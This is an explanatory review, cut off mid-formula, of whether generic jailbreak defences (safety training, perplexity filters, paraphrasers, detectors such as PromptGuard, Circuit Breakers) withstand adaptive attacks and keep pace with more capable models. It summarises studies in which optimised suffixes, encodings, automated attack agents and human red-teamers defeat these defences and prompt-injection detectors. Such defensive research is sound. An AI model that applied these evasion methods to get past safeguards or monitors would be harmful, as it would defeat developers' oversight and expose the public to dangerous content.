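# Generic defences against jailbreaking: whether they stop attacks and whether they keep up with more capable models

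## What jailbreaks and generic defences are

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to produce output its developer built safeguards to prevent. The attacker is the model's own user, who needs only a chat window or access to a programming interface. By early 2023 a public website, JailbreakChat, was collecting such prompts and letting visitors vote on which ones worked. Researchers and AI companies have responded with dozens of defences. Many are generic, meaning their designers intend them to work for any model, any harmful subject and any attack. Sceptics claim that generic defences give little protection and become impractical as models grow more capable.

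### How models refuse, and how users get round it

A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. With only that training, it will often supply harmful material to anyone who asks, so developers add layers of safeguards. In safety training, people or other models mark sample replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and the developer adjusts the model until acceptable replies, including refusals, become much more likely. System instructions are text the developer places before every conversation, and they can list subjects the model should decline. Filters are separate programs that read the user's request, the model's reply or both, and can block either.

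Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a filter that uses small classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to detect biology requests to Claude Fable 5. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes that request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic trained these classifiers to block one defined area of harm, whereas a generic filter has to recognise every sort of harm.

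A harmless experiment shows what a jailbreak does to safety training. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) trained three small open models to prefer replies that avoided the word "purple". When asked what colour comes from mixing red and blue, one trained model replied that it was "intermediate between the two". On ordinary test questions, all three models avoided the word every time. Kim and colleagues then used a program to search for a string of characters to add after the question, keeping changes that made a reply beginning with "Purple" more likely. With these strings added, no model avoided the word more than 3.5% of the time.

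Safety training is vulnerable partly because it works through examples. A model refuses most reliably when a request resembles those examples, so an attacker looks for a prompt that differs enough from them. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, also point to a conflict between training a model to be helpful and training it to be harmless, which a well-made prompt can exploit.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define jailbreaks formally in *SoK*, a survey of the field. The attacker starts with a harmful prompt *P* that the model *M* would refuse, applies a transformation *T*, and sends *T(P)* instead. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the reply, *M(T(P))*, fulfils the intent of *P*. A transformation that works for a wide range of harmful prompts is a universal jailbreak, while a narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few forbidden outputs. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025),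 in *JailbreaksOverTime*, describe a universal jailbreak as an exploit to which the user can attach any payload. They believe most jailbreaks in circulation are universal, since people can share and reuse them.

Prompt injection is a different attack, although people often use the term to mean jailbreaking, as the software developer Willison (2024) has complained. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is the user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that the harms differ too. Jailbreaks usually concern content that is dangerous to the public, while injections concern harms such as leaked private data or emails the user never authorised. OWASP, a foundation that ranks software security risks, instead counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Many studies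 test defences against both, so a headline figure for "attacks" may include injections.

### The kinds of generic defence

The simplest generic defences add instructions. The developer puts a safety reminder into the system instructions, or appends a string of text that an optimiser has found to encourage refusals. The user's request still reaches the model intact, so the defence works only if the added text influences the reply more than the request does. Luo and Han tested two defences that append an optimised string against five representative attacks on two older models, and each cut attack success by only about 2% on average.

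Other defences alter or screen the input. A paraphraser rewrites the request, aiming to keep its meaning but remove the attacker's exact wording. Retokenisation splits the same words into different fragments before the model processes them. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, which catches the gibberish that some automated attacks produce.

Training on known attacks changes the model itself. The developer collects jailbreaks, pairs them with refusals and trains the model further on the pairs. This adds little computation to later answers, but the developer must repeat the work for each model.

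General harm detectors are separate models that check requests and replies for a long list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard is the best known. Meta's PromptGuard checks requests for signs of a jailbreak. Some detectors use the main model's internal states instead of text.

In the purple experiment, an output detector that discards every reply containing "purple" would defeat all the attacks, because the definition of harm is exact. Nobody has an exact definition of dangerous chemistry advice. Kim and colleagues therefore separate two ways a defence can fail. The developer may define harm badly, or may define it well but fail to enforce the definition.

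### The baseline defences of 2023

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested the standard defences from image-recognition research on small chat models. It used an automated attack from earlier that year, which searches for a 20-token suffix that stops the model from refusing, in a search of 500 steps. A token is a word or a fragment of one.

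The perplexity filter caught nearly every attack. It also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions, a rate that Jain and colleagues called untenable for a filter that drops whatever it flags. They then let the attacker optimise for fluent text as well. The search program could not easily satisfy both aims, but with a ten-token suffix about a third of the attacks got past the filter.

The most striking result came from paraphrasing, which cut attack success on a model called Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no attack attached. Removing the attack only restores a model's normal refusals, so paraphrasing did little for Alpaca, which complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. Its attack success rate fell only from 96% to 88%. Paraphrasing also reduced the quality of ordinary answers by 10% to 15%, and an attacker with full knowledge of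 the paraphraser could make it reproduce the attack string word for word.

Retokenisation was less effective. It lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna to 52% and made the model slightly more willing to answer harmful requests without an attack string. Training on harmful prompts written by people left the attack success rate at 95% or 96%. Jain and colleagues could not practically train on machine-made attacks because finding a single attack string could take hours.

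They were more hopeful than researchers on image recognition had been, because programs that search for attack text were slow and weak, but they warned that this might change quickly. But the perplexity filter became less effective largely because of attacks in fluent language, which give it little to detect. Against Luo and Han's five attacks, a perplexity filter cut success by only 19% on average. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) still lists the 2023 defences of perplexity filtering and paraphrasing among the main proposals, alongside safety reminders and Llama Guard.

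### What the measures mean

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, for which an attack obtains the forbidden output. The choice matters because an attack can try the same request many times. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison that gave one attack a single try per request and the other the best of 392. If a request has a 1% chance of getting through on each try, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The same model can therefore look nearly safe or nearly defenceless, depending on how the tries are counted.

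The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks. Computing overhead is the extra processing a defence requires and the delay it causes. The most protective combination that Luo and Han recommend cut attack success by 97%, but it added about two seconds to each answer and lowered answer quality by 9%. On two newer small models, it also rejected about 8% of a set of borderline but harmless prompts. Purpose-built systems can require much less extra processing. The first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to computation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) added 3.5%.

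All these numbers depend on who is attacking. A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks against a defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack for that specific defence. White-box attackers can see the model's internals, while black-box attackers see only its responses.

Kim and colleagues showed how far static and adaptive results can differ. They retrained their purple models on ten attack strings, then tested them on ten new strings that the search program had found using the earlier versions of the models. The retrained models avoided the word every time. When the program searched again with the retrained models as its target, avoidance fell to between 0% and 8.7%. Retraining did slow the search on one model, from 500 steps to 2,300. These were small models and the attacker had white-box access, but Nasr and colleagues later got similar reversals on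 most of twelve published defences.

### When harmful requests are rare

A filter can achieve a low attack success rate and still be unusable because it blocks too many harmless requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and every harmful request would succeed without a filter. A filter that catches 95% of them reduces the attack success rate from 100% to 5%. If it also blocks 5% of harmless requests, it stops 950 harmful requests a day and 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct.

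| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful stopped per day | Harmful missed per day | Harmless blocked per day | Harmless blocked for each harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 950 | 50 | 49,950 | 53 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 999 | 1 |
| 42% | 1% | 420 | 580 | 9,990 | 24 |

The bottom row is close to what researchers have measured. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal states. At a 1% false positive rate, no such detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average across twelve families of known jailbreaks, even though none of the attackers had adapted to the detector. One detector, set for 5% false positives on curated prompts, flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Detectors of hijacked AI agents also raise mostly false alerts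 when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports about twelve false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. If only 0.1% were attacks, four in a thousand of the same detector's alerts would be true.

An attack success rate means little without the false positive rate at the same setting, as tests of PromptGuard show. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *JailbreakRadar* that PromptGuard cut the success rate of one of the strongest attacks they tested to 0%. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that it also flagged every harmless request without a jailbreak, a false positive rate of 1.00. When Piet and colleagues held it to a 1% false positive rate, it missed 13.1% of jailbreaks.

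Some developers deliberately have a classifier block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. These extra blocked requests are called the safety margin. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests and diverted them to a weaker model. The company then retrained the classifier and reported about 85% fewer diversions. Diverted users still get an answer, so a false positive inconveniences them less than a flat refusal would.

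### The two parts of the claim

Failure to protect is about today's defences and attackers. The evidence for it would be adaptive attackers with black-box access and modest means regularly obtaining forbidden output, against many kinds of generic defence running at a false positive rate users would tolerate. The evidence against it would be a generic defence that holds up under long red-teaming (authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards to find weaknesses) by skilled people who know how it works. Good results in static tests count for little. A single break after months of expert work is also weak evidence of failure, because a defence that is so hard to break already stops most attackers. If purpose-built classifiers succeed, the claim about generic defences could still be true, but it would matter much less in practice.

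A defence could fail to scale in several ways as models become more capable. It might stop fewer attacks, or it might need more compute and produce more false positives to hold the attack success rate steady. The success rate might also stay the same while each leaked answer becomes more dangerous. The cleanest evidence would come from running the same defence and the same attacks on models that differ only in capability. Increases in attack success, compute or false positives would support the claim that the defence fails to scale, and flat or falling results would count against it.

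Evidence of that kind is hard to get, and other trends can be mistaken for it. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data and did not update it. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The rise came from changes in users' jailbreaks and would have happened even if the models had not improved. Conversely, Luo and Han found in pilot runs that their attacks almost never worked on the leading commercial models, but they attributed this to the companies' extensive internal safety mechanisms, so the result does not show that capability itself makes a model robust.

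There are three competing views of the evidence. The first is that generic defences do not stop a determined attacker, because anyone who can study or probe a defence can find a way round it. The second is that defences fall behind as models grow more capable, so protection that was adequate for one generation becomes too weak or too burdensome for the next. The third view disagrees with both, and holds that several layers of purpose-built classifiers protect well enough against the most serious harms while keeping the burden on developers and users acceptable.

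## The case that generic defences do not stop a determined attacker

Attackers act after a defence is released, so they can study it, probe it and keep adjusting until an attack works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a study of defences for image classifiers, that an attacker needs only one working method, while a developer who claims robustness has to show that no method works. This is even harder for a generic defence, because it has to cover every harmful subject and every style of attack.

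If this argument is right, a defence that stops nearly every attack on a fixed list should still fail when a capable attacker targets it specifically. Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, tested this on twelve published defences. The designers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them. The team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

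### What the attackers could see and spend

The twelve defences work in four ways. Spotlighting, prompt repetition and Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) change the text around the request. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors. Data Sentinel and MELON set traps that rely on a secret their designers assume the attacker does not know.

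Nasr and colleagues used several attackers, chosen to suit each defence. One was a language model without safety training that learned by trial and error. It was given the original paper's description of the defence, wrote an attack, received the defended system's reply and a score, and tried again. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions per request, and further training made it better at beating that particular defence. In the jailbreak tests, part of the score came from the probability that the defended model assigned to a harmful reply. Some programming interfaces show these probabilities, but a chat window does not, so this attacker had somewhat more than ordinary black-box access. Against RPO, the team also used a white-box search.

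A second automated attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new variants of the most promising attempts so far and another model to grade the results from 1 to 10. It could query the defended system up to 800 times in each scenario. When the defence was a detector, the attacker also received the detector's verdict and confidence score.

The third attacker was a group of more than 500 people, whom Nasr and colleagues recruited through a contest with $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote attacks, typed them into a web page, watched the AI system respond step by step, and revised them. The organisers did not tell them that some of the challenges had a defence in place.

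### The two defences against jailbreaks

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers faced jailbreaks. The other ten faced prompt injections, so the direct evidence on jailbreaking comes from these two.

RPO is a string of 20 tokens that the developer adds after every request. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, found the string through a search that alternates between two steps. The first step takes a harmful request *x* and picks, from a set *A* of known jailbreaks, whichever currently works best. The second step edits the string *p* until the model is more likely to refuse. In simplified form, the search tries to solve

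min over *p* of [ max over *a* in *A* of *L*(*a*(*x*), *p*) ]

where *L* is small when the model refuses. The result is a string that holds up against the worst attack in *A*, which is a much weaker property than holding up against the worst attack there is.

Here *A* contained three attacks: an automated suffix search, a method in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, and handwritten prompts from JailbreakChat. Against the rewriting method, RPO cut the success rate on GPT-4 from 50% to 6% of 100 harmful requests. On a broader benchmark of six attacks, four of them outside *A*, the average success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%. Zhou and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker that could optimise against the string itself, and success on Vicuna rose only from 16% to 20%. They proved bounds on how far the protection carries over to new attacks, but these weaken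 as the new attack becomes more likely to be stronger than those in *A*. Nasr and colleagues used stronger attacks and succeeded 98% of the time.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) gave a better reason to expect a defence to generalise. Zou and colleagues argued that the internal state behind a harmful answer does not depend on the trick that elicited it, so the developer needs no list of tricks. They recorded the model's internal states while it processed harmful replies, then trained it so that the same replies produced states at right angles to the originals, rather than training it to recognise attacks. A second training objective preserved the states for harmless conversations. A model that starts on a harmful answer should then break off or lapse into nonsense. On Llama-3-8B, average attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across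 nine kinds of attack and plain harmful requests, with almost no loss on ordinary benchmarks.

A month later, Schwinn (2024) reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* 100% success against the same models, after making a few simple changes to a kind of attack that had succeeded 9.6% of the time in Zou and colleagues' own tests. The attack manipulates the numbers into which a model converts words, which ordinary users cannot do, and Schwinn accepted that the result might not carry over to realistic attackers. Later in 2024, Li, Han and colleagues reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that experienced people using only a chat window, with up to 30 minutes each, broke Circuit Breakers on 51.7% of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker, which also worked through text, reached 100%.

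The figures of 98% and 100% may be too high. An automated classifier helps decide whether a reply in this benchmark is harmful, and its score was also part of the attacker's training signal. Nasr and colleagues warn that such classifiers can be wrong and that attackers learn to exploit them. Some of the replies counted as successes may therefore be useless to an expert, but this would have to be true of a great many of them before either defence could be considered effective.

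### What the prompt-injection tests add

Most of the other ten defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles email, travel bookings or workplace messages. The attacker wins if the agent carries out the injected task, such as sending a particular email. The table gives results for seven defences added to an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one column gives results for GPT-5 Mini. Attack success is the share of 80 scenarios in which the attacker won.

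| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt repetition | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

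(For Protect AI, Nasr and colleagues left out tasks that the detector made impossible by accident, so its row is not strictly comparable.)

PIGuard did best with Gemini, at 71%, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. PromptGuard left the agent about as useful as before but barely hindered the attacker. With Gemini, the typical successful attack took 13 queries without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. Even PIGuard added only a few dozen queries to a successful attack, though it did stop some attacks altogether.

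GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than Gemini in every row, including the one with no defence. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search beat the undefended model in three scenarios out of four. A developer who relied on the fixed attack would therefore have measured perfect security for a vulnerable model. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise the attack success rates on GPT-5 Mini further.

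The remaining three defences did no better. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore injected instructions. Its designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search reached 96%. Against StruQ, which also relies on training, the attack worked in every case the team tried. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as safe if the model returns the key. The trained attacker found text that passed this check and still switched the model to a different task, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy.

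Attacks on MELON give a rough measure of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a substitute prompt that the attacker is not supposed to know, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time even with no knowledge of MELON, and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. When MELON protected an agent running on GPT-5, only one or two in a hundred worked. A contest like this therefore shows what a motivated crowd can do with many tries, but it gives little evidence of how likely one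 person is to succeed in a few hours.

Not all of this evidence applies directly to jailbreaks, because six of the ten defences guard against instructions in text that comes from somewhere other than the user. Spotlighting, prompt repetition, StruQ and MetaSecAlign help a model distinguish the user's instructions from this outside text, while Data Sentinel and MELON look for signs that the text has taken control. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the failure of these six defences is at most indirect evidence.

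The results for the four detectors are more relevant to jailbreaking, because these detectors, or tools built the same way, also screen for jailbreaks. Three of them are small classifiers that their developers trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Many successful injections looked like routine office messages, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of genuine mail. Jailbreakers can make their requests look ordinary too, but a jailbreak has to produce forbidden content, which a second filter can look for in the reply, whereas an injection can succeed by getting an agent to send a harmless-looking email. Jailbreakers also have an advantage, because they write the whole prompt and can keep the conversation going, while the author of an injection usually has to plant a text and wait. The detector results make it likely that generic input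 detectors also fail against adaptive jailbreaks, but the rates of 71% to 94% are for injections and may differ for jailbreaks.

### One forbidden word

None of these results shows whether the defences failed because harm was badly defined or because the definition was weakly enforced. An attacker can obtain a harmful output that the developer's definition misses, or one that the definition covers but the defence fails to prevent. With real harms, an outsider often cannot tell which happened, because nobody can write down the full set of harmful outputs. Kim and colleagues avoid this difficulty in an experiment they call the Purple Problem, where the only forbidden output is the word "purple". The definition is then exact, so any failure is a failure of enforcement.

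Kim and colleagues generated 3,552 questions on 17 topics, from sport to fairy tales. Each question contained the word, which invited the model to use it. Before any training, the three small models avoided the word only 11% to 15% of the time. The experiment favoured the defender, because the training data contained no labelling mistakes and a defence could succeed even if it made the model less useful. It failed on usefulness only if the answers became something like gibberish.

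A tenth of the data was enough for the trained models to score perfectly on ordinary questions, so a shortage of examples does not explain why they failed against optimised strings. Kim and colleagues then put three common input defences in front of the trained models: a paraphraser, a set of example conversations in which the model declines such questions, and a perplexity filter. They attacked each combination first with the strings they already had and then with an attack adapted to the defence. The table gives the share of questions on which the defence kept the word out of the response, from the worst of the three models to the best.

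| Defence added to the trained model | Existing attack strings | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 99.6% to 100% | 10.2% to 37.5% |
| Example refusals | 0% to 100% | 0% to 6.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% to 24.2% |

The perplexity filter is the clearest example of a generic defence that fails against an adapted attack. It separated the original attack strings from genuine questions perfectly. But the adapted attacks scored as more ordinary than nearly all genuine questions, so any threshold that caught them would have blocked nearly all of those questions too. The attacker only needed text that looked ordinary and still worked. Kim and colleagues argue that every input defence has a similar gap, because it judges the request by an indirect sign, while the rule it enforces is about the model's answer.

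Kim and colleagues justify using white-box attackers by arguing that attacks found on open models often work on closed ones. Even so, their experiment is better evidence about whether enforcement can work in principle than about what an outside attacker could do to a commercial service.

Only output filtering can enforce the one-word rule exactly, and Kim and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for researchers. They also showed that it "solves" some real benchmarks. One test of toxic language counts a reply as toxic if a scoring tool rates it above 0.5. When they used the same tool as a filter, the toxicity rate fell from 41% to zero for GPT-4 and from 92% to zero for a Claude model, with no loss on a standard reading-comprehension test.

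That result should not reassure a developer much, because the same program both filtered the outputs and judged them. It shows that checking outputs can enforce a definition of what to block, but leaves open whether the definition is any good. When Kim and colleagues used the classifier from another safety benchmark, HarmBench, as a filter, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers to the harmless reading-comprehension questions, and the model's score fell from 51.7 to 16.8. Output filtering also adds delay, and a system that has to check a complete answer cannot show it to the user word by word.

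The Purple Problem therefore supports a narrower version of the sceptics' claim. Training a model to refuse and screening its inputs both failed to enforce even a ban on one word. With output filtering, the difficulty is defining what to block, and a generic filter needs a definition that covers every kind of harm. A filter for one area of harm has much less to define, and this is where defenders of purpose-built classifiers disagree with the sceptics.

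### Why training on known attacks generalises badly

In the purple experiment, retraining the model on known attacks worked only until the attacker searched for new ones. The training examples come from past attacks, so the attacker looks for a new one that the model still handles badly.

Researchers on image recognition went through the same cycle for about a decade. Attackers change a picture too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier name the wrong object. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 review of that record, begins with ten methods for detecting altered images, all of which two researchers evaded in 2017. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, the signal an attacker uses to find the small change that most increases the classifier's error. Existing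 attacks stalled without it, so the classifiers looked robust. Athalye and colleagues reconstructed a usable signal and broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partially.

By then researchers knew they had to test against adaptive attacks, and many did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen more published defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Designers are evidently poor judges of how hard they have attacked their own defences. RPO fits the pattern: its designers' adaptive test reduced its protection by four points, and an outside one reduced it to almost nothing.

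One approach in the 2018 group did hold up, and it shows what training on attacks requires. Its designers did not collect attacks in advance. At every step of training they computed the most damaging change to each picture for the model as it then stood, and trained on that. With *θ* for the model's settings, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label and *δ* for the change, the objective is

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in [−*ε*, *ε*] of loss(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ]

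The training recomputes the inner maximum as the model changes, so the attacks used in training stay up to date. But with *ε* at about 3% of the brightness range, the classifier named only 47% of small test pictures correctly under attack, and this kind of training gives limited protection against other types of change.

Language models lack the two things that made this possible, a limit on the attack and an efficient way to find the worst case. A small *ε* is a sensible limit for pictures, because if a larger change turns a cat into a dog, "dog" is the right answer. Jailbreaks have no such limit, because a model should never give the forbidden answer, whatever the prompt. A program can also search for the worst picture by following the gradient, since pictures vary smoothly, but text changes word by word. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that there is little hope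 of building jailbreak defences on the principled foundations that image researchers had, and those researchers have not solved even the simpler problem.

Slow searches, the second difference, make automated attacks harder, but they protect the defender less than people hoped in 2023. Rando and colleagues point out that only the attacker has an alternative. People find the strongest jailbreaks by hand, using role play, persuasion and long conversations, and they cannot supply the thousands of fresh attacks an hour that a training loop needs. RPO's inner maximum ranged over only three known attacks for the same reason, since there was no practical way to search over all the others.

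The precedent is limited because an image classifier has to give some answer to every picture, while a language model can refuse, and a developer can add other checks around it. Zou and colleagues also argued, fairly, that a model takes many steps to write a long harmful answer, and a defence can intervene at each one. Their defence was the most serious attempt to avoid repeating the history of image classifiers, so its failure is stronger evidence against generic defences than the failure of another input filter would be.

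### Cheaper attackers

Adaptive attacks can now be at least partly automated, so they may no longer be limited to the few attackers with the skill to design one for each defence. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that such attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needed careful, separate work. Nasr and colleagues have since used one search program, with little adjustment, against eight different defences, although human participants still outdid it.

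*Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that invent attack algorithms by writing code, testing it and improving it. The new algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones. They succeeded on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that developers can use to screen content. Earlier algorithms succeeded on at most 50%. The agents had white-box access, which outsiders have only to open models. With such agents, an attacker who lacks the expertise or patience to develop an attack may now need only a subscription and some computing time. Developers can run the agents too, and *Claudini* proposes them as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

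Most of these methods rely on repeated attempts, which a defender can see. A natural countermeasure is to examine a user's requests together and block anyone who sends many variations of the same request. Work on such "stateful" defences against jailbreaks has only just begun. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that attackers can get round one version by exploiting the way it groups similar requests. The researchers tested only one implementation, which they had built themselves, and they suggest improvements, so the result counts against the idea but does not yet refute it. Companies can also suspend accounts and limit queries, and critics object that experiments that allow attackers many queries ignore these obstacles.

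Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got through when they combined several detectors, and they doubt that adding more would solve the underlying problem. None of the twelve defences they tested, however, was a classifier for a single area of harm. They also concede that detectors are easy to deploy and block some "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks", which makes them a useful but limited part of a wider defence. For example, generic defences can stop an attacker who pastes in a well-known jailbreak and gives up when it fails.

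## The case that defences fall behind as models grow more capable

A defence that stops casual attackers today may not stop them when the next model arrives, for four main reasons. Safety training may cover a shrinking part of what a model can do. A filter weaker than the model may miss harmful requests that the model can interpret. A filter as strong as the model may cost too much. And expert requests may look the same whether or not the person asking means harm.

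### Safety training covers less than the model can do

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. One is "competing objectives", the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Luo and Han also describe. Once the model has begun to comply, its training on ordinary text makes it far more likely to continue than to stop.

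Wei and colleagues point to the training objective of InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. In simplified form, the developer adjusts the model to maximise

reward − *β* × drift + *γ* × fit

where reward is a score learned from people's ratings, drift is the distance between the model's replies and those of its earlier version, and fit is how well it still predicts ordinary text. The last two terms keep the model fluent and useful, but they also penalise it for refusing where the earlier version would have answered. The conflict is in the objective itself, so making the model larger does not remove it.

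The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model gains its abilities from a huge and varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can handle many kinds of request that its safety training did not cover. Wei and colleagues tried harmful requests written in a common computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear reply to 91% of them, mostly because it could not read them. The more capable GPT-4 could read them, but its safety training had not covered this new skill, and it complied with 34%.

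Wei and colleagues tested the first explanation by reversing the part of an attack that was supposed to create the conflict. Instructions that discouraged refusals worked on 8 of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, while the opposite instructions worked on none. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3, the leading models of the time.

Those models are now obsolete, but the argument about scale does not depend on them. Every new skill a model gains gives attackers another way to disguise a request, and they can combine disguises. Ten disguises that work in any combination give 1,023 possible attacks, and twenty give more than a million, so a developer who adds training examples for one disguise at a time will not keep up. Combinations were among the strongest attacks in Wei and colleagues' tests. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement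 Learning Alignment* (2026) also starts from the idea that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together.

The best reply is that safety training can also draw on the model's growing abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company now teaches its reasoning models the text of its safety policies and trains them to reason about what is safe. OpenAI reports that this made them safer than earlier models even as their capabilities increased. A model that can reason about a policy may recognise a disguised request even if it has not seen that disguise before. This helps more with mismatched generalisation than with competing objectives, because the model is still pulled towards being helpful.

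Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4, the more capable model, was harder to attack than GPT-3.5 Turbo in some ways and easier in others. Several role-play attacks, for example, worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only measurements across many models can show which effect is larger.

### Whether a filter has to match the model

A filter around the model could make up for gaps in its training. Wei and colleagues argue that the filter would have to be as sophisticated as the model it protects, a condition they call "safety-capability parity". A filter cannot flag a harmful request written in an encoding it cannot decode, and as the model becomes more capable than the filter, there are more messages that only the model can decode. Replies could also get past the filter, since a very capable model might be able to hide information in innocent-looking text.

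One objection is that judging a request can take less skill than answering it. A guard can notice that someone is asking how to make a toxin without knowing how to make one. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of fairly small open models, to read a written policy and decide whether a text breaks it. They outperformed gpt-5-thinking, one of the company's main reasoning models, on an internal test that required the right verdict under several policies at once. But that test measured how well a guard applies a policy. Withstanding an attack is harder, as the *Claudini* results against the smaller model showed.

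A better objection is that a guard can use the model's own understanding of a request through a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal states. If the model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer, those states should contain information about that meaning. Probes also need little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

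A probe therefore gets some of the benefit of a stronger model without being a large model itself. It still has to classify the model's internal states correctly. Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless science requests than its separate classifiers did. Tehabsim and colleagues tested generic detectors of this kind and found that they missed most known attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

### A theorem about fast filters

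Cryptographers have since formalised the parity argument. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no fast filter can reliably screen prompts.

They consider a developer who puts a filter in front of a powerful, untrusted model. The filter can learn by querying the model but has no access to the model's internals. It has to run much faster than the model and let ordinary prompts through. The proof assumes that ordinary prompts are varied, because otherwise the filter could keep a list of them. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long series of computing steps, each of which needs the result of the one before.

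Under these assumptions, take any source of varied, innocent prompts. Ball and colleagues proved that there is a model, and a source of adversarial prompts, for which two things hold:

- The adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful output.
- No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones, except by a very small margin.

The model also behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose it.

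The proof uses a puzzle from 1996. Its creator picks two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, and chooses a random number *r*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

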